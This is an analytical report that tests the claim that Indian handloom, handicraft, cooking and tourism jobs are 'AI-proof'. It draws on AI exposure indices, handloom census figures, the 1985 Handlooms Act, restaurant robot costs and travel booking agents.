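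The comparison is also with Claude's users in general, not with Indian employers. The Ashoka researchers date the conversations to 5–12 February 2026, the same week that Anthropic (2026) studied in its March usage report. One week is a short sample for seasonal work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related requests surge around filing deadlines, and a February sample could similarly miss work tied to Indian festivals or the summer holidays.

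Between 2018–19 and 2025, wage employment outside farming grew at both ends of the exposure range. *India’s Jobs in Transition* gives these changes in the share of workers:

| Occupations | Felten index | Eloundou index |
|---|---:|---:|
| Least exposed fifth | +1.6 points | +1.2 points |
| Most exposed fifth | +0.6 points | +0.6 points |

Occupations between the 40th and 80th percentiles of exposure saw little or no change. The researchers attribute almost half of the total increase of 3.3 percentage points to the least exposed occupations. That is correct on the Felten index, where the share is 48%, but the share is only 36% on the Eloundou index.

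These figures do not show that low exposure protected anyone. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, so much of the growth came before generative AI could have affected it. Jobs for mining and construction labourers grew by about 14.8 million, which demand for new buildings and roads could explain without AI. The growth figures by exposure also leave out the self-employed, and therefore many of the weavers, potters and guides whom Goyal presumably had in mind.

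Women's average exposure is 35% higher than men's on the Felten index and 15% higher on the Eloundou index, and people aged 24 to 35 score slightly above the working-age average. The size of these gaps depends on how each index is scaled, so their direction is more reliable. Finance, information technology, real estate and professional services are the most exposed industries, while construction, mining and manufacturing are among the least exposed. Goa and Kerala, both popular with tourists, are among the more exposed states, but the state averages cover all work outside farming and cannot show whether tourism is the reason.

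### From occupations to a hotel

To score an industry, the Ashoka researchers averaged the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of workers in each. The same method works for a single business. Imagine a hotel in which 60% of the staff clean, cook or carry luggage and have an exposure of 0.1. Another 25% wait at tables or supervise others, at 0.3, and 15% are clerks who handle bookings and accounts, at 0.8. The hotel's exposure is then:

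0.60 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.255

AI could do most of the work of the hotel's clerks, who are 15% of the staff but account for 47% of its exposure score. No one in the hotel has the average exposure of 0.255, and an official who saw only that average might think it low and put hotels on a safe list.

A change in the average can also mislead. If the hotel replaced all its clerks with software, the average exposure of the remaining staff would fall to about 0.16. The hotel would look safer because its most exposed workers had lost their jobs. A useful table of sectors would therefore show how many workers are in each range of exposure, now and in earlier years.

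### Replacement and outdated ratings

None of these indices can reliably distinguish replacing workers from augmenting them. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by giving collaborative use half weight, but this reflects how people work with Claude now, not what employers will do with the time saved.

In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it.

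Other US evidence is weaker but points the same way. Anthropic used a household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It did find a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in other jobs or returned to education.

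Ratings also go out of date as models improve. Eloundou and colleagues considered the language models of early 2023 and counted image generation only as extra software. When Gmyrek and colleagues revised the ILO's 2023 scores two years later, they raised those of web developers and several financial occupations, because models had learned to handle images, sound and tasks with several steps. They lowered the scores of many clerical jobs, because experience showed that people still had to do much of the work in some tasks that had scored as high as 0.9 in the 2023 index, such as taking meeting notes. Since the corrections went in both directions, an analyst cannot update an old index by raising every score. Even the revised index describes the technology at the start of 2025.

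### What robots can do in late 2026

All these scores mainly concern software, and Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to robots tend to be less exposed to LLMs. A list of the occupations least exposed to LLMs will therefore contain many manual jobs that robots might eventually do. For craft work and cooking, the scores' limited coverage of robots is a more serious problem than any error in the ratings.

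Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) helps fill this gap with a separate index for the United States, published on 30 September. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. Robots can already perform, mostly in limited settings, about three-quarters of physical job tasks, which make up 34% of all working hours. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed. Nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled environments.

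A general-purpose robot would have to move between many such tasks in places not set up for it, such as a crowded restaurant kitchen or a weaver's home. The three-quarters figure combines what different robots can do, often under favourable conditions, so it does not show that any single machine can work this way.

Cost is an even larger obstacle. Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of US job tasks, and Anthropic estimates that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices fall as they have in the past. The share in India is probably smaller because wages are much lower there.

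Robots' abilities have also grown steadily but slowly. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not. If that rate continued, the quarter of physical tasks now beyond them would shrink to about a fifth in ten years. Better AI could speed this up, and cheaper manufacturing could lower robot prices faster than in the past. Even so, general-purpose robots look unlikely to replace Indian cooks or craft workers on a large scale before 2032.

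Robots are still relevant, because US jobs more exposed to them had larger declines in pay and employment over the past 50 years. Together, robots and LLMs can now affect about 80% of US job tasks, measured by working time. The remaining work is either highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots lack. Jobs built around this work are more promising candidates for "AI-proof" professions than those ranked lowest by an index that covers only software.

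### A task survey for India

American task descriptions are a poor guide to many Indian jobs. A receptionist at a small guesthouse in Jaipur may also carry bags, buy vegetables and negotiate with taxi drivers. A US description of a hotel desk clerk is unlikely to include all of these tasks, so US data would overstate the receptionist's exposure to AI. The same data could understate the exposure of office workers at a large Indian firm that divides their work into narrow, repetitive jobs.

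*India's Jobs in Transition* proposes surveying workers in various occupations across India about which tasks they do and how they use AI. The researchers particularly want to know how important each task is within a job. The results would help show where AI automates Indian work and where it makes workers more productive, and could guide training policy.

The ILO's work in Poland offers a partial model. The survey there asked workers to rate what AI could do with particular tasks and to say whether they did those tasks themselves. Experts then reviewed the ratings, and the final scores for manual tasks were notably lower than the workers' own. If the experts were right, Indian weavers and cooks would still be the best source on what their work involves and how long each part takes, but people who know AI should help rate what it can do with each task.

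An Indian survey would also have to interview people who work at home or for themselves, and do so in their own languages, or it would miss much of the craft workforce. A weaver's tasks change slowly, so researchers could reuse the same task descriptions for several years and update only the AI ratings as new models and machines appear.

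## Testing the claim for handloom and handicrafts

Goyal made his boldest claim about handloom and handicrafts, saying "no amount of AI" could replace what India has. The ILO scores support his claim for work at the loom, since textile handicraft workers average only 0.13. But the trade also involves designing the cloth, preparing the yarn, setting a price and finding a buyer. And weavers were losing customers to machines long before generative AI existed.

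### A sari and a clay pot, step by step

The table compares a patterned silk sari with a decorated clay pot. It includes ordinary machines as well as AI because craft workers can lose customers to both, but under the working definition, only losses to AI count against calling a craft "AI-proof".

| Step | Handwoven sari | Clay pot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI can draw motifs and suggest colours in minutes, but someone must turn them into a pattern the loom can weave | AI can suggest shapes and colours, but the potter must judge whether the clay will hold |
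| Preparing materials | Machines can wind and dye yarn; AI adds little | Machines can mix clay; AI adds little |
| Making | A power loom can weave close copies of many designs | Moulds and presses can form plain pots; a motor can turn the wheel while the potter shapes the clay |
| Finishing | Machines can press cloth; people still trim threads and look for faults | Modern kilns control the firing; printed transfers can replace simple painting |
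| Pricing | AI can compare similar saris online, but needs the weaver's records to know what the work cost | Much the same |
| Selling | AI can write listings, translate and answer buyers | The same, though someone must still pack a fragile pot |

AI is most useful in design and selling, the first and last steps of the process. In the steps between, artisans compete mostly with machines that have existed for decades. Different people often do these steps, so if AI draws the motif, a designer may lose work while the weaver keeps working as before. In a family that does every step itself, the same software only saves some time.

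A jacquard creates the pattern in a sari by lifting selected warp (lengthwise) threads before each crosswise thread passes through. Older jacquards read the pattern from punched cards. Electronic ones use digital controls, which PIB's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026) credits with faster, more flexible and more intricate weaving. An electronic jacquard isn't AI, but it shortens the process of turning an AI-drawn motif into cloth and eliminates the work of punching cards.

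AI use in pottery is at an earlier stage. A team from the National Institute of Fashion Technology in Rae Bareli visited a pottery centre in Prayagraj in July 2026 and proposed using AI for product design and colour selection, according to Hindustan Times' *AI, modern design tools set to reshape Prayagraj's pottery tradition* (2026). Women there were already training on modern machines. The proposal would leave shaping and firing to them. It is too early to know whether the new designs will sell.

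### What the word "handmade" protects

A machine cannot make a handwoven sari, however close the copy, so in this sense Goyal is right by definition. A buyer who insists on handwoven cloth has to buy a weaver's work. But weavers' livelihoods also depend on whether there are enough such buyers and whether they pay enough for weavers to live on.

India's *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act* of 1985 defines a handloom as any loom other than a power loom. An official sub-committee later considered changing the definition but recommended keeping it in its "purest form", because the weaver does not use power. The Ministry of Textiles accepted this advice, India Retailing reports.

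Electronic jacquards make the boundary less clear. The weaver still works the loom by hand, but electronics control which threads are lifted. Draft labelling rules, summarised in Economic Laws Practice's *New Marking Requirements for Handlooms* (2026), describe a handloom as a machine on which "the weaver manually controls the entire weaving process". An electronic jacquard arguably fails that test, yet the government helps handloom weavers to buy them. If officials also allowed a small motor, the cloth could still be called handloom while the industry needed fewer weavers. The legal protection therefore depends on the government's willingness to maintain it.

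Neither definition covers who designed the cloth, so a weaver can copy an AI-generated pattern exactly and truthfully sell the result as handloom. Buyers who care mainly about the labour may not mind, but those who think they are paying for a weaver's imagination probably would, and they could not tell from a handloom label that the pattern was AI-generated.

The trade in imitations gives some indirect evidence that buyers value handwork. The gamosa is a woven cotton cloth that people in Assam use and give as a gift. According to The Sentinel's *Assam Pushes for Lab to Tell Real Gamosas Apart From Powerloom Fakes*, markets fill before the spring festival of Bihu with much cheaper power-loom versions from cities such as Surat and Ludhiana, and traders reportedly pass some of them off as handloom. They would have little reason to lie unless some customers preferred handloom or would pay more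 for it. But the trade also shows how easily traders can sell cheaper copies to people who want handloom.

Even specialists struggle to identify power-loom copies, and shoppers are much less likely to spot them. The state's textile laboratory in Guwahati can test the quality of yarn and fabric, but cannot tell whether a gamosa was woven by hand or by machine. Officials told The Sentinel that the nearest approved laboratory, in Kolkata, had not consistently given satisfactory results on suspected power-loom cloth.

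None of this shows how much extra buyers will pay. A shop could find out by displaying matched pairs of handloom and power-loom saris, telling a random half of its customers how each was woven, and comparing what the two groups buy. It could then repeat the test with two handwoven saris, one designed by a weaver and one by AI. Purchases would be better evidence than a questionnaire, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when they aren't spending their own money.

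Buyers have to pay much more for handwoven cloth if it takes a long time to weave. Suppose a sari takes ten days at the loom and the weaver earns 360 rupees a day, so the weaving costs 3,600 rupees. If a power loom can make a similar sari for 200 rupees in labour and running costs, the handwoven one must sell for 3,400 rupees more, before any difference in traders' margins. Some wedding customers will pay that, but people buying an everyday sari mostly won't.

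### How many weavers remain

In its August 1984 statement of reasons for the 1985 Act, the government attributed handloom's disadvantage against mills and power looms to "inherent technological constraints" and said the main obstacle to the industry's development was the lack of an adequate marketing system. India had been reserving some cloth for handlooms since 1950.

India has held four handloom censuses, in 1987–88, 1995–96, 2009–10 and 2019–20, as the textiles minister told the upper house of Parliament in a reply recorded by Rajya Sabha (2024). NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, from a Delhi economic research institute, compares the last two:

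| | 2009–10 | 2019–20 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handloom workers (millions) | 4.33 | 3.52 | −19% |
| Handloom households (millions) | 2.78 | 3.14 | +13% |
| Average days worked a year | 183 | 208 | +14% |

NCAER finds it puzzling that the number of households rose while the number of workers fell. One possible explanation is that fewer people were each doing more of the work. Multiplying workers by average days worked gives about 793 million days of work in the earlier census and 733 million in the later one, a fall of 8%. If the averages apply to everyone counted, the amount of work fell much less than the number of workers.

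Generative AI cannot have caused any of this decline, because the latest census ended before ChatGPT appeared. Power looms are an obvious cause, but the totals alone don't show how much of the decline came from them and how much from weavers leaving for better-paid work.

The latest census counted 3.52 million handloom workers, of whom 2.67 million were weavers and 0.85 million did supporting work such as winding yarn, preparing the warp and dyeing. PIB still gives 3.52 million as the current figure. More than 72% of the workers were women, and nearly nine in ten looms were in rural areas. The census covers only handloom, so it leaves out potters, woodcarvers and metalworkers.

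Other official surveys find far fewer weavers. Using the PLFS, NCAER counted 1.45 million, including power-loom weavers. Two business surveys together gave 1.38 million. The PLFS can miss seasonal migrants because it includes only people who have lived in a household for at least six months, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Its occupation groups are also too broad to separate handloom weavers from power-loom weavers. India's full occupation codes distinguish the two, and NCAER recommends using these codes and testing different counting methods in a pilot survey.

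If official counts of weavers differ by more than a factor of two, the government could easily miss a 10% fall in employment caused by AI when deciding whether handloom work is "AI-proof".

The power-loom industry is a large employer too. A 2013 survey found about 2.49 million power looms and 4.42 million workers, according to Technical Textiles' *Powerloom Sector in India’s Textiles*. Protecting handloom weavers from power looms therefore means limiting the work of other people, many of whom are presumably not well paid either.

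### What weavers earn

In the 2019–20 census, 67% of handloom households had an income below 5,000 rupees a month, 26% had between 5,000 and 10,000, and about 7% had more (Textile Value Chain, *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers*, 2020). These figures look much better than those of 2009–10, when an estimated 99% of weaver households earned less than 5,000 rupees and the average was 3,042.

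Inflation accounts for most of the improvement. Consumer prices in India roughly doubled over the decade, so 5,000 rupees in 2009–10 bought about as much as 10,000 rupees in 2019–20. The share of households below that level fell from 99% to about 93%.

Such low earnings suggest that little of any premium buyers pay for handwork reaches most weavers. They also help explain why people leave the trade. If young people refuse to weave, the number of handloom workers will fall even if weavers lose no orders to AI. A ministry that recommends weaving as a safe career should publish the earnings next to the recommendation.

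### How the 1985 Act works

The Act lets the central government reserve particular kinds of cloth for handlooms. An advisory committee must first consider, among other things, whether weavers traditionally make the article on handlooms and how many jobs the reservation is likely to create. Once an order takes effect, nobody may weave that article on any other kind of loom, although existing producers have three months to stop.

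The government has reserved 11 categories of textiles for handlooms, including silk and cotton saris with decorative metallic borders, towels, lungis, bedspreads, shawls and woollen tweed, according to Apparel Resources. It also reports that the chief administrator of Namakkal, a district in Tamil Nadu, warned power-loom owners to obey the Act. The reservations apply only to articles with certain technical specifications, so a manufacturer can presumably change the fibre or border and legally sell something similar.

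Since 16 June 2026, offenders have faced up to three months in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, or both. Anyone who continues after a conviction faces a further daily fine. Under the law, the government also takes the cloth and the power loom unless a court decides that this is unnecessary. Officers must return seized goods if no prosecution begins within six months.

Enforcement has produced very few criminal cases. Lokmat Times reports that officials inspected 1,114,667 power looms in the three financial years and eleven months to February 2022 and lodged 218 first information reports (the police records that open a criminal investigation), or about one per 5,100 looms. An earlier three-year count in Indian Bureaucracy's *Central & State Implementing Agencies inspected 971163 powerlooms during last three years* works out to about one per 5,900.

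These numbers could mean that most power-loom owners obey the law or that inspectors rarely catch those who don't. Inspections covered about 280,000 looms a year, roughly 11% of the number in the 2013 survey. At that rate, the average loom would be inspected about once in nine years. An owner who wanted to weave reserved cloth would have had little to fear, though the new fines may change that a little.

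Loom inspections also do not check what shops tell their customers. When a member of Parliament asked about false handloom claims, the Ministry of Textiles pointed to its inspections of power-loom producers. Yet the government has acknowledged that some power-loom and mill products are sold as handloom, according to Business Standard's *Original Handloom Products*.

The Act lets the government permit power looms to make a reserved article for export if foreign demand exceeds what handlooms can meet. Goyal hopes India will lead the world in handloom, but the government could use this exception to give the resulting orders to power looms. A plan to create jobs for weavers through exports would need a commitment to use the exception sparingly.

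### A compulsory label

India has had a voluntary Handloom Mark since 2006. The draft labelling rules would require it on everything sold as handloom, and shops would need documents that link each product to a weaver or loom. In March 2026 India told the World Trade Organization that it proposed to bring the rules into force on 1 October. They become binding only after the government publishes them in its official gazette.

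Records of origin are probably a better defence against imitations than laboratory tests, given the trouble laboratories have had in Assam. But they could harm the people they are meant to protect. Every producer, including a woman with one loom at home, would have to apply for registration, pay a fee, pass an inspection and keep records of yarn, production and sales. A weaver not covered by a registration could no longer legally call her own cloth handloom. By the end of June 2026 there were only 29,402 registrations, while the census had counted 2.82 million looms, though the gap is smaller than these figures suggest because one registration can cover a cooperative with many looms.

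### Who gains from better tools

The best figures on new technology in Indian handloom are for electronic jacquards. According to PIB, weavers who received them produced 55% more a day on average, and their daily wage rose from 360 to 560 rupees. Their monthly income rose by almost the same proportion, from 9,600 to 15,000 rupees, so they seem to have earned more by producing more each day, without working more days.

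With 55% higher output, the sari that took ten days to weave takes about six and a half. At 560 rupees a day, the weaver still receives about 3,600 rupees for it, so the weaver gained the whole benefit and the sari became no cheaper to weave.

This is a very good result for those weavers, but it may be hard to repeat across the industry. The cost of weaving did not fall, so lower prices probably did not attract the extra customers. A limited number of weavers may be able to sell 55% more cloth at the old price, but if every weaver wove that much more and total sales stayed the same, the industry would need about 35% less labour (1 ÷ 1.55 = 0.65). PIB also gives no comparison with similar weavers who kept their old equipment. Those who received jacquards were probably already better off than most, since one weaver's 9,600 rupees was well above what most handloom households earned in 2019–20.

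A new workshed had a less impressive effect. Daily production rose by 53% and daily earnings by 42%, but working hours rose by 60%. If the hours are also a daily average, weavers earned about 11% less per hour. More room and better light apparently helped people work longer, which they may well have wanted.

AI tools for handloom are newer, and there is less evidence on how well they work. A government-backed competition at IIT Delhi in August 2026 attracted more than 2,500 participants, with 100 teams presenting their work. The winners included AI-enabled platforms and cleaner dyeing systems, and officials announced a centre for handloom technology at the institute, according to *Handloom Hackathon 2.0 Wraps at IIT Delhi with Tech Solutions* (2026). IANS's *Institutional partnerships to strengthen handloom sector, empower weavers* (2026) quotes the official hope that such partnerships will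 "reduce manual effort" and improve weavers' livelihoods. Weavers would welcome less effort per metre of cloth, but it protects employment only if sales grow.

Whether weavers gain from AI design tools will depend largely on who deals with the customer. A merchant who supplies patterns and pays weavers by the piece can use AI to save on designers, and has no reason to pay the weavers more. A weaver who sells directly keeps the saving and can offer customers more choice. The government's Indiahandmade website, which sells directly to the public, had signed up 4,186 weavers and artisans by June 2026, equal to about 0.1% of the handloom workforce. About 150,000 weavers and handloom businesses had joined the marketplace where government offices buy goods. Weavers can also sell directly in other ways, but a tool that writes product listings will be of little use to most of them until they have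 their own goods to sell.

### Cheaper copying

AI can also help the weaver's competitors. A textile firm can photograph a new sari, ask software for twenty variations and send the best to a power loom or fabric printer. Firms copied designs long before AI, but a person had to redraw each one. If copying takes hours instead of weeks, a weaver has less time to sell a new design before cheap versions appear. Under the working definition, any resulting loss of work counts as an effect of AI, even though a power loom makes the cloth.

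Existing law offers limited protection against this. The 1985 Act controls which looms may weave certain articles, so it does not clearly stop a firm from printing a similar pattern on mill cloth. A geographical indication mainly protects a product's name, and a traditional motif usually has no identifiable author who could claim copyright. The gamosa has a geographical indication, yet power-loom copies fill Assam's markets.

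A member of Parliament raised an earlier version of this problem in 2013, asking whether screen printing and computer-aided embroidery had made the Act redundant and how this affected embroiderers and block printers. The minister replied that they had not (Lok Sabha, *Handloom Reservation Act*, 2013). That answer is reasonable for weavers of reserved cloth, but the Act already did little for embroiderers and block printers because they do not work on looms.

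### How much exports could help

India exported handloom goods worth about 13.3 billion rupees in 2025–26. The largest buyers were the United Arab Emirates, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Spain. Handicraft exports, excluding handmade carpets, were about twelve times as large, having grown by 6.1% in a year to 158.6 billion rupees, according to Reporter Post's *India’s Textile Exports See Modest Growth, Cross Rs. 3.16 Lakh Crore*. India's total textile exports, including handicrafts, grew by 2.1% to about 3.16 trillion rupees. Handloom made up only 0.4% of that total.

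Handloom exports come to about 3,800 rupees a year for each worker in the census. Doubling them would therefore add at most about 315 rupees to an average worker's monthly income, before paying for yarn, transport and everyone else in the trade. Particular towns or weavers of expensive cloth could still gain a lot, but foreign buyers are unlikely to support 3.5 million people soon. Handicrafts start from a much stronger position.

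### Which workers meet the definition

Whether craft workers meet the working definition depends more on their role and customers than on whether the business counts as handloom or handicraft.

| Workers | Judgement at five years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weavers of intricate cloth whose buyers can trace its origin | Pass | The work needs dexterity, and buyers want handwork |
| Weavers of mid-priced patterned cloth | Unknown | AI may help competitors to copy designs faster |
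| Weavers of plain cloth | Pass | AI changes little, though power looms remain a serious threat |
| Yarn winders, warpers and dyers | Pass | AI changes little, though ordinary machines can do much of the work |
| Potters who shape and decorate by hand | Pass, with less confidence | The work needs dexterity, but evidence on sales is thin |
| People who only draw motifs or choose colours | Probably fail | AI can do much of the work cheaply |
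| Clerks who write listings and answer buyers | Probably fail | AI can do most of these tasks |

Weavers of plain cloth show the limits of a list of "AI-proof" jobs. They qualify because AI is unlikely to make their position much worse, but many are poor and could still lose their work to power looms. Weavers of intricate cloth have better prospects if they can prove who made it and keep a fair share of the price.

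A ten-year judgement is much less certain. Robots will probably still struggle to handle delicate yarn in a weaver's home, but there is little need for them to, since a power loom can already make the cloth. For weavers, the larger uncertainty is whether customers will still pay for handwork when machines can copy almost any new pattern within a day.

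## Testing the claim for cooking and tourism

Unlike weavers, cooks and hotel workers are protected from distant competitors. A power loom in Surat can supply a market in Assam, but cooks have to prepare most meals near the people who eat them, and cleaners have to work at the hotel. Restaurants can still install machines, though, and travellers can ask a chatbot to do what a travel agent used to do.

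### From the menu to the doorstep

AI can draft a menu, describe the dishes and estimate ingredient costs in a few minutes, but a chef still has to taste the food and judge whether the kitchen can produce sixty plates of it on a Saturday night.

Restaurants can hand ordering to software more easily than any other step. In January 2026 Swiggy, an Indian delivery platform, connected its services to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Customers can fill a basket, apply coupons, track a delivery or book a table by talking to a chatbot. Ordinary apps had already removed much of the work of answering the phone, so chatbot ordering mostly threatens the phone work that remained.

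Preparation and cooking are harder to hand over to AI, and in India ordinary machinery has saved more of this labour than AI has. The clearest figures come from Akshaya Patra, a charity that cooks school meals. Ahmad (2018), in *Akshaya Patra takes tech help to better feed 1,761,734 children a day*, compared the charity's new kitchen in Hyderabad with its oldest one in Bengaluru. The Hyderabad kitchen made about 100,000 meals a day with 30 staff, while the Bengaluru kitchen made 85,000 with 80. At the Bengaluru rate, 100,000 meals would take 94 people. The two kitchens may cook different dishes, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference.

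In June 2026 the charity Akshaya Patra opened a kitchen in Gorakhpur with machines that make about 40,000 rotis (flatbreads) an hour, according to its *Built to serve thousands. Designed to make every meal count* (2026). If a cook can make 100 an hour by hand, matching that output would take 400 cooks, more than a charity would be likely to hire. The charity also fed 55,000 children on the first day, up from 35,000 before, so the machines are doing some work that nobody would have been paid to do.

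A roti machine is not AI, so under the working definition it does not count as evidence that cooking is vulnerable to AI. Newer restaurant equipment comes closer to counting. Mukunda Foods, an Indian company, sells a wok machine that tosses the ingredients, controls the heat and displays what to add and when. Eshwar K Vikas of Mukunda told TechGraph that this work used to need skilled and experienced chefs. The person at the machine still has a job, but more people can do it, so the restaurant can pay less for it, a loss that would not show up in a count of kitchen staff.

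Mukunda has equipped more than 3,000 kitchens in 22 countries, according to Analytics India Magazine. Its customers include Rebel Foods, which runs delivery-only kitchens, and the dumpling chain Wow! Momo. Vikas told The Better India that clients find the machines three to four times as fast as manual work, and that India has more than 3.5 million food outlets. These figures come from a seller and are a few years old. Even if all 3,000 kitchens were in India, they would make up less than 0.1% of the country's food outlets.

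### What a robot cook would cost in India

Flippy, a robot arm made by the US company Miso Robotics, can fry and portion more than 40 menu items. It costs a restaurant about $5,000 a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet your new robot fry cooks*). At the average exchange rate for 2025, that is about 437,000 rupees, or nearly 15 times a monthly wage of 30,000 rupees. Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, says Flippy can double a short-order cook's output. Even then, each portion would cost about seven times as much to prepare as one from a cook on that wage.

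But the price may fall a long way. Hull also says an arm that cost $80,000 to produce five years ago now costs 80% less, or about $16,000. Spread over five years, that comes to roughly 23,000 rupees a month before maintenance, software and profit. A manufacturer that sold a similar machine in India at close to that cost could interest a busy city chain.

So far, few restaurants have adopted cooking robots, even where wages are high. Miso had 14 Flippy units in use at the end of 2025, down from 17 two years earlier. Hull attributes the company's flat revenue to the development of a new model. A Manhattan restaurant built around a different robot arm closed within a year and reopened with more human staff. The salad chain Sweetgreen sold its kitchen-automation division, but the buyer paid $186 million, so some investors still expect kitchen automation to work.

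Low wages also reduce how much money AI can save a small business. Rogelberg cites a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and IBM, which considered a bakery with five workers earning $48,000 a year each. An AI system that inspected ingredients and saved 6% of their work would be worth about $14,000 a year, less than the cost of developing and maintaining it. If the five bakers were in India and earned 15,000 rupees a month each, the system would save 54,000 rupees a year, or about $600. A supplier could spread the development cost over thousands of bakeries, but each bakery would still need a camera and someone to look after it.

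### Robots that carry plates

Robots that carry food to tables are much cheaper. They cost between 150,000 and 1 million rupees in India, according to ThePrint's *Indian restaurants are using robots*. Spread over five years, that is 2,500 to 16,700 rupees a month, so the cheaper models already cost less than a waiter.

Restaurants that use robot waiters have kept their human ones. At Roseate House in Delhi, four or five servers look after a 132-seat restaurant, and the floor manager sends out the robot at busy times. A floor manager in Mohali told ThePrint that the robots sometimes malfunction once a day, and that one took table 2's meal to the wrong table. A highway restaurant in Murthal has assigned a separate team to operate its robot, according to Open Magazine's *Robot waiter at Murthal dhaba* (2026). The robots carry food, but people still have to load the trays, answer questions and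 deal with complaints.

The owner of a robot restaurant that opened in Bhubaneswar in 2019 found that he still needed people to plate the food and manage the machines. He concluded that robots in Indian restaurants were more for amusement than for solving problems, although he thinks the machines have since improved.

A Hilton hotel in Gurugram planned to test a robot that serves welcome drinks in the lobby, starting in April 2026. The manager said that an employee who would otherwise only serve these drinks could take on more meaningful work. That may well happen there, but a hotel that opens next year could hire one fewer person, and records of dismissals would not show the lost job.

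Delivery riders have some of the same protection. Software can assign their orders and plan their routes, but a machine that replaced them would have to get through Indian traffic and climb stairs to reach customers' flats.

### Different kitchens, different prospects

A restaurant chef changes the menu, tastes, corrects mistakes and trains juniors, and some diners come for that chef's cooking. A canteen cook makes large amounts of a few dishes, which suits machines. Lianhe Zaobao's *Robots prepare grilled and fried dishes on-site* (2026) describes an automated "micro kitchen" in Singapore, where employers are short of workers. It is designed for places such as canteens and can fry, bake and stir-fry on site. Indian canteens have less reason to buy one while wages stay low.

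Fast-food chains standardise their recipes and portions, so a machine has less variation to handle. Delivery-only kitchens are even more exposed to automation. Their customers never see who cooks, so a preference for human service doesn't protect the cooks' jobs. The owner can also design the room around the equipment. Ajay Agrawal, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that restaurants must redesign the whole system to get the full benefit of robots, which is difficult in a cramped existing kitchen.

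Cooks could also lose work to food factories elsewhere. The US company Chef Robotics announced in April 2026 that its robots had completed 100 million servings in production, according to Industrial Automation India's *Chef Robotics 100 Million Servings India Implications* (2026). If Indian factories adopted such robots and sold prepared meals to canteens, the canteens would need fewer cooks even if they bought no robots.

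### Planning and booking a trip

Tourism combines some of the work AI does best with some of the work it does worst.

| Step | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Compare places and draft an itinerary | Judge unusual needs and check local conditions |
| Booking | Search, compare and, with access and permission, reserve | Arrange complicated group trips and settle disputes |
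| Customer service | Answer routine questions at any hour | Handle emergencies and decide on exceptions |
| Translation | Translate signs, messages and much ordinary speech | Interpret when a mistake would be serious |
| Guiding | Tell the history of a monument through a phone | Lead a group, adapt to it and keep it safe |
| Transport | Plan routes and assign drivers | Drive in most places |
| Housekeeping | Schedule rooms and predict supplies | Clean rooms and make beds |
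| Hospitality | Check guests in and remember their preferences | Welcome guests and put problems right |

An AI agent is software that takes several steps towards a goal instead of only answering a question. A traveller might ask for a four-day trip to Rajasthan for under 40,000 rupees. The agent can search for trains and hotels that fit together and propose a plan. If a travel company gives the agent access, it can also book the trip once the traveller approves. Companies have begun to provide that access. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Expedia and Booking.com so that users could search for trips inside a conversation.

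This does the most harm to agents who earn a commission on simple flights and hotel rooms. An agent who arranges a pilgrimage for forty elderly people has more to offer, especially when a train is cancelled and the group needs beds that night. But that agent may still need fewer assistants to compare prices and write to hotels.

New businesses are unlikely to employ many of the people affected. In April 2023, India had 1,497 recognised tourism startups employing 13,919 people, or about nine each, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India as a Tourism Hub* (2026). Some of these startups work on AI-enabled travel planning.

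Travel agencies may also lose some legal protection from competitors. NITI Aayog's *Unlocking Growth in Tourism and Hospitality Sector* (2026) recommends removing the minimum capital, education and experience requirements for registering as a tour operator or travel agent. This would make it easier for one person with good software to compete with a small office, which would help newcomers but probably not the clerks who work in those offices now.

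The Hotel Association of India's *HAI Engage Vol 6 Issue 3* (2026) describes hospitality as driven by people and supported by technology. That description fits cleaning and cooking well, but it fits clerical work much less, and clerical work made up nearly half the exposure in the earlier hotel example.

Evidence on job losses at Indian travel agencies and hotel desks is still missing. The tourism ministry's dashboard divides employment only into direct and indirect jobs, so it would not show a fall in the number of travel clerks. The PLFS could provide more detail, but a national sample contains few people in such small occupations, so the estimates would fluctuate from year to year.

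### Translation and the work of guides

Translation software can let guides serve visitors whose language they do not speak, but it also reduces what a guide can charge for speaking Japanese or French. This affects fairly few foreign visitors. In 2025, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and Spain accounted for about 12% of arrivals, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada accounted for 44%, according to figures in the Ministry of Tourism's *Annual Tourism Snapshot 2025* (2026). Many Indian tourists also travel to states where people speak another language, but AI is less reliable when a conversation moves between Indian languages.

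A phone can already recite the history of a fort, so guides who only do that are in a weak position. Guides who choose the route, notice that a child is tired and get the group past a queue offer more than information. This fits the ILO's AI exposure scores, which are much lower for guides than for travel clerks. Guides most need visitors who are willing to pay for company as well as information.

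### How many jobs and how many visitors

Officials and hotel owners usually say that Indian tourism supports 84.6 million jobs. The Ministry of Tourism's *India Tourism Snapshot* divides these into 36.9 million direct jobs, in businesses that serve tourists, and 47.73 million indirect jobs, among their suppliers. A farmer whose vegetables reach a hotel kitchen may therefore be counted in the total. According to PIB, direct jobs make up 5.82% of all employment, and direct and indirect jobs together make up 13.34%.

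The ministry estimates both numbers by combining the PLFS with tourism accounts for 2015–16. Its direct and indirect totals grew by almost the same percentage in the latest year, 11.08% and 11.13%, which suggests that it applies old proportions to new employment data. The published total might therefore barely change even if AI eliminated half of all booking clerks' jobs.

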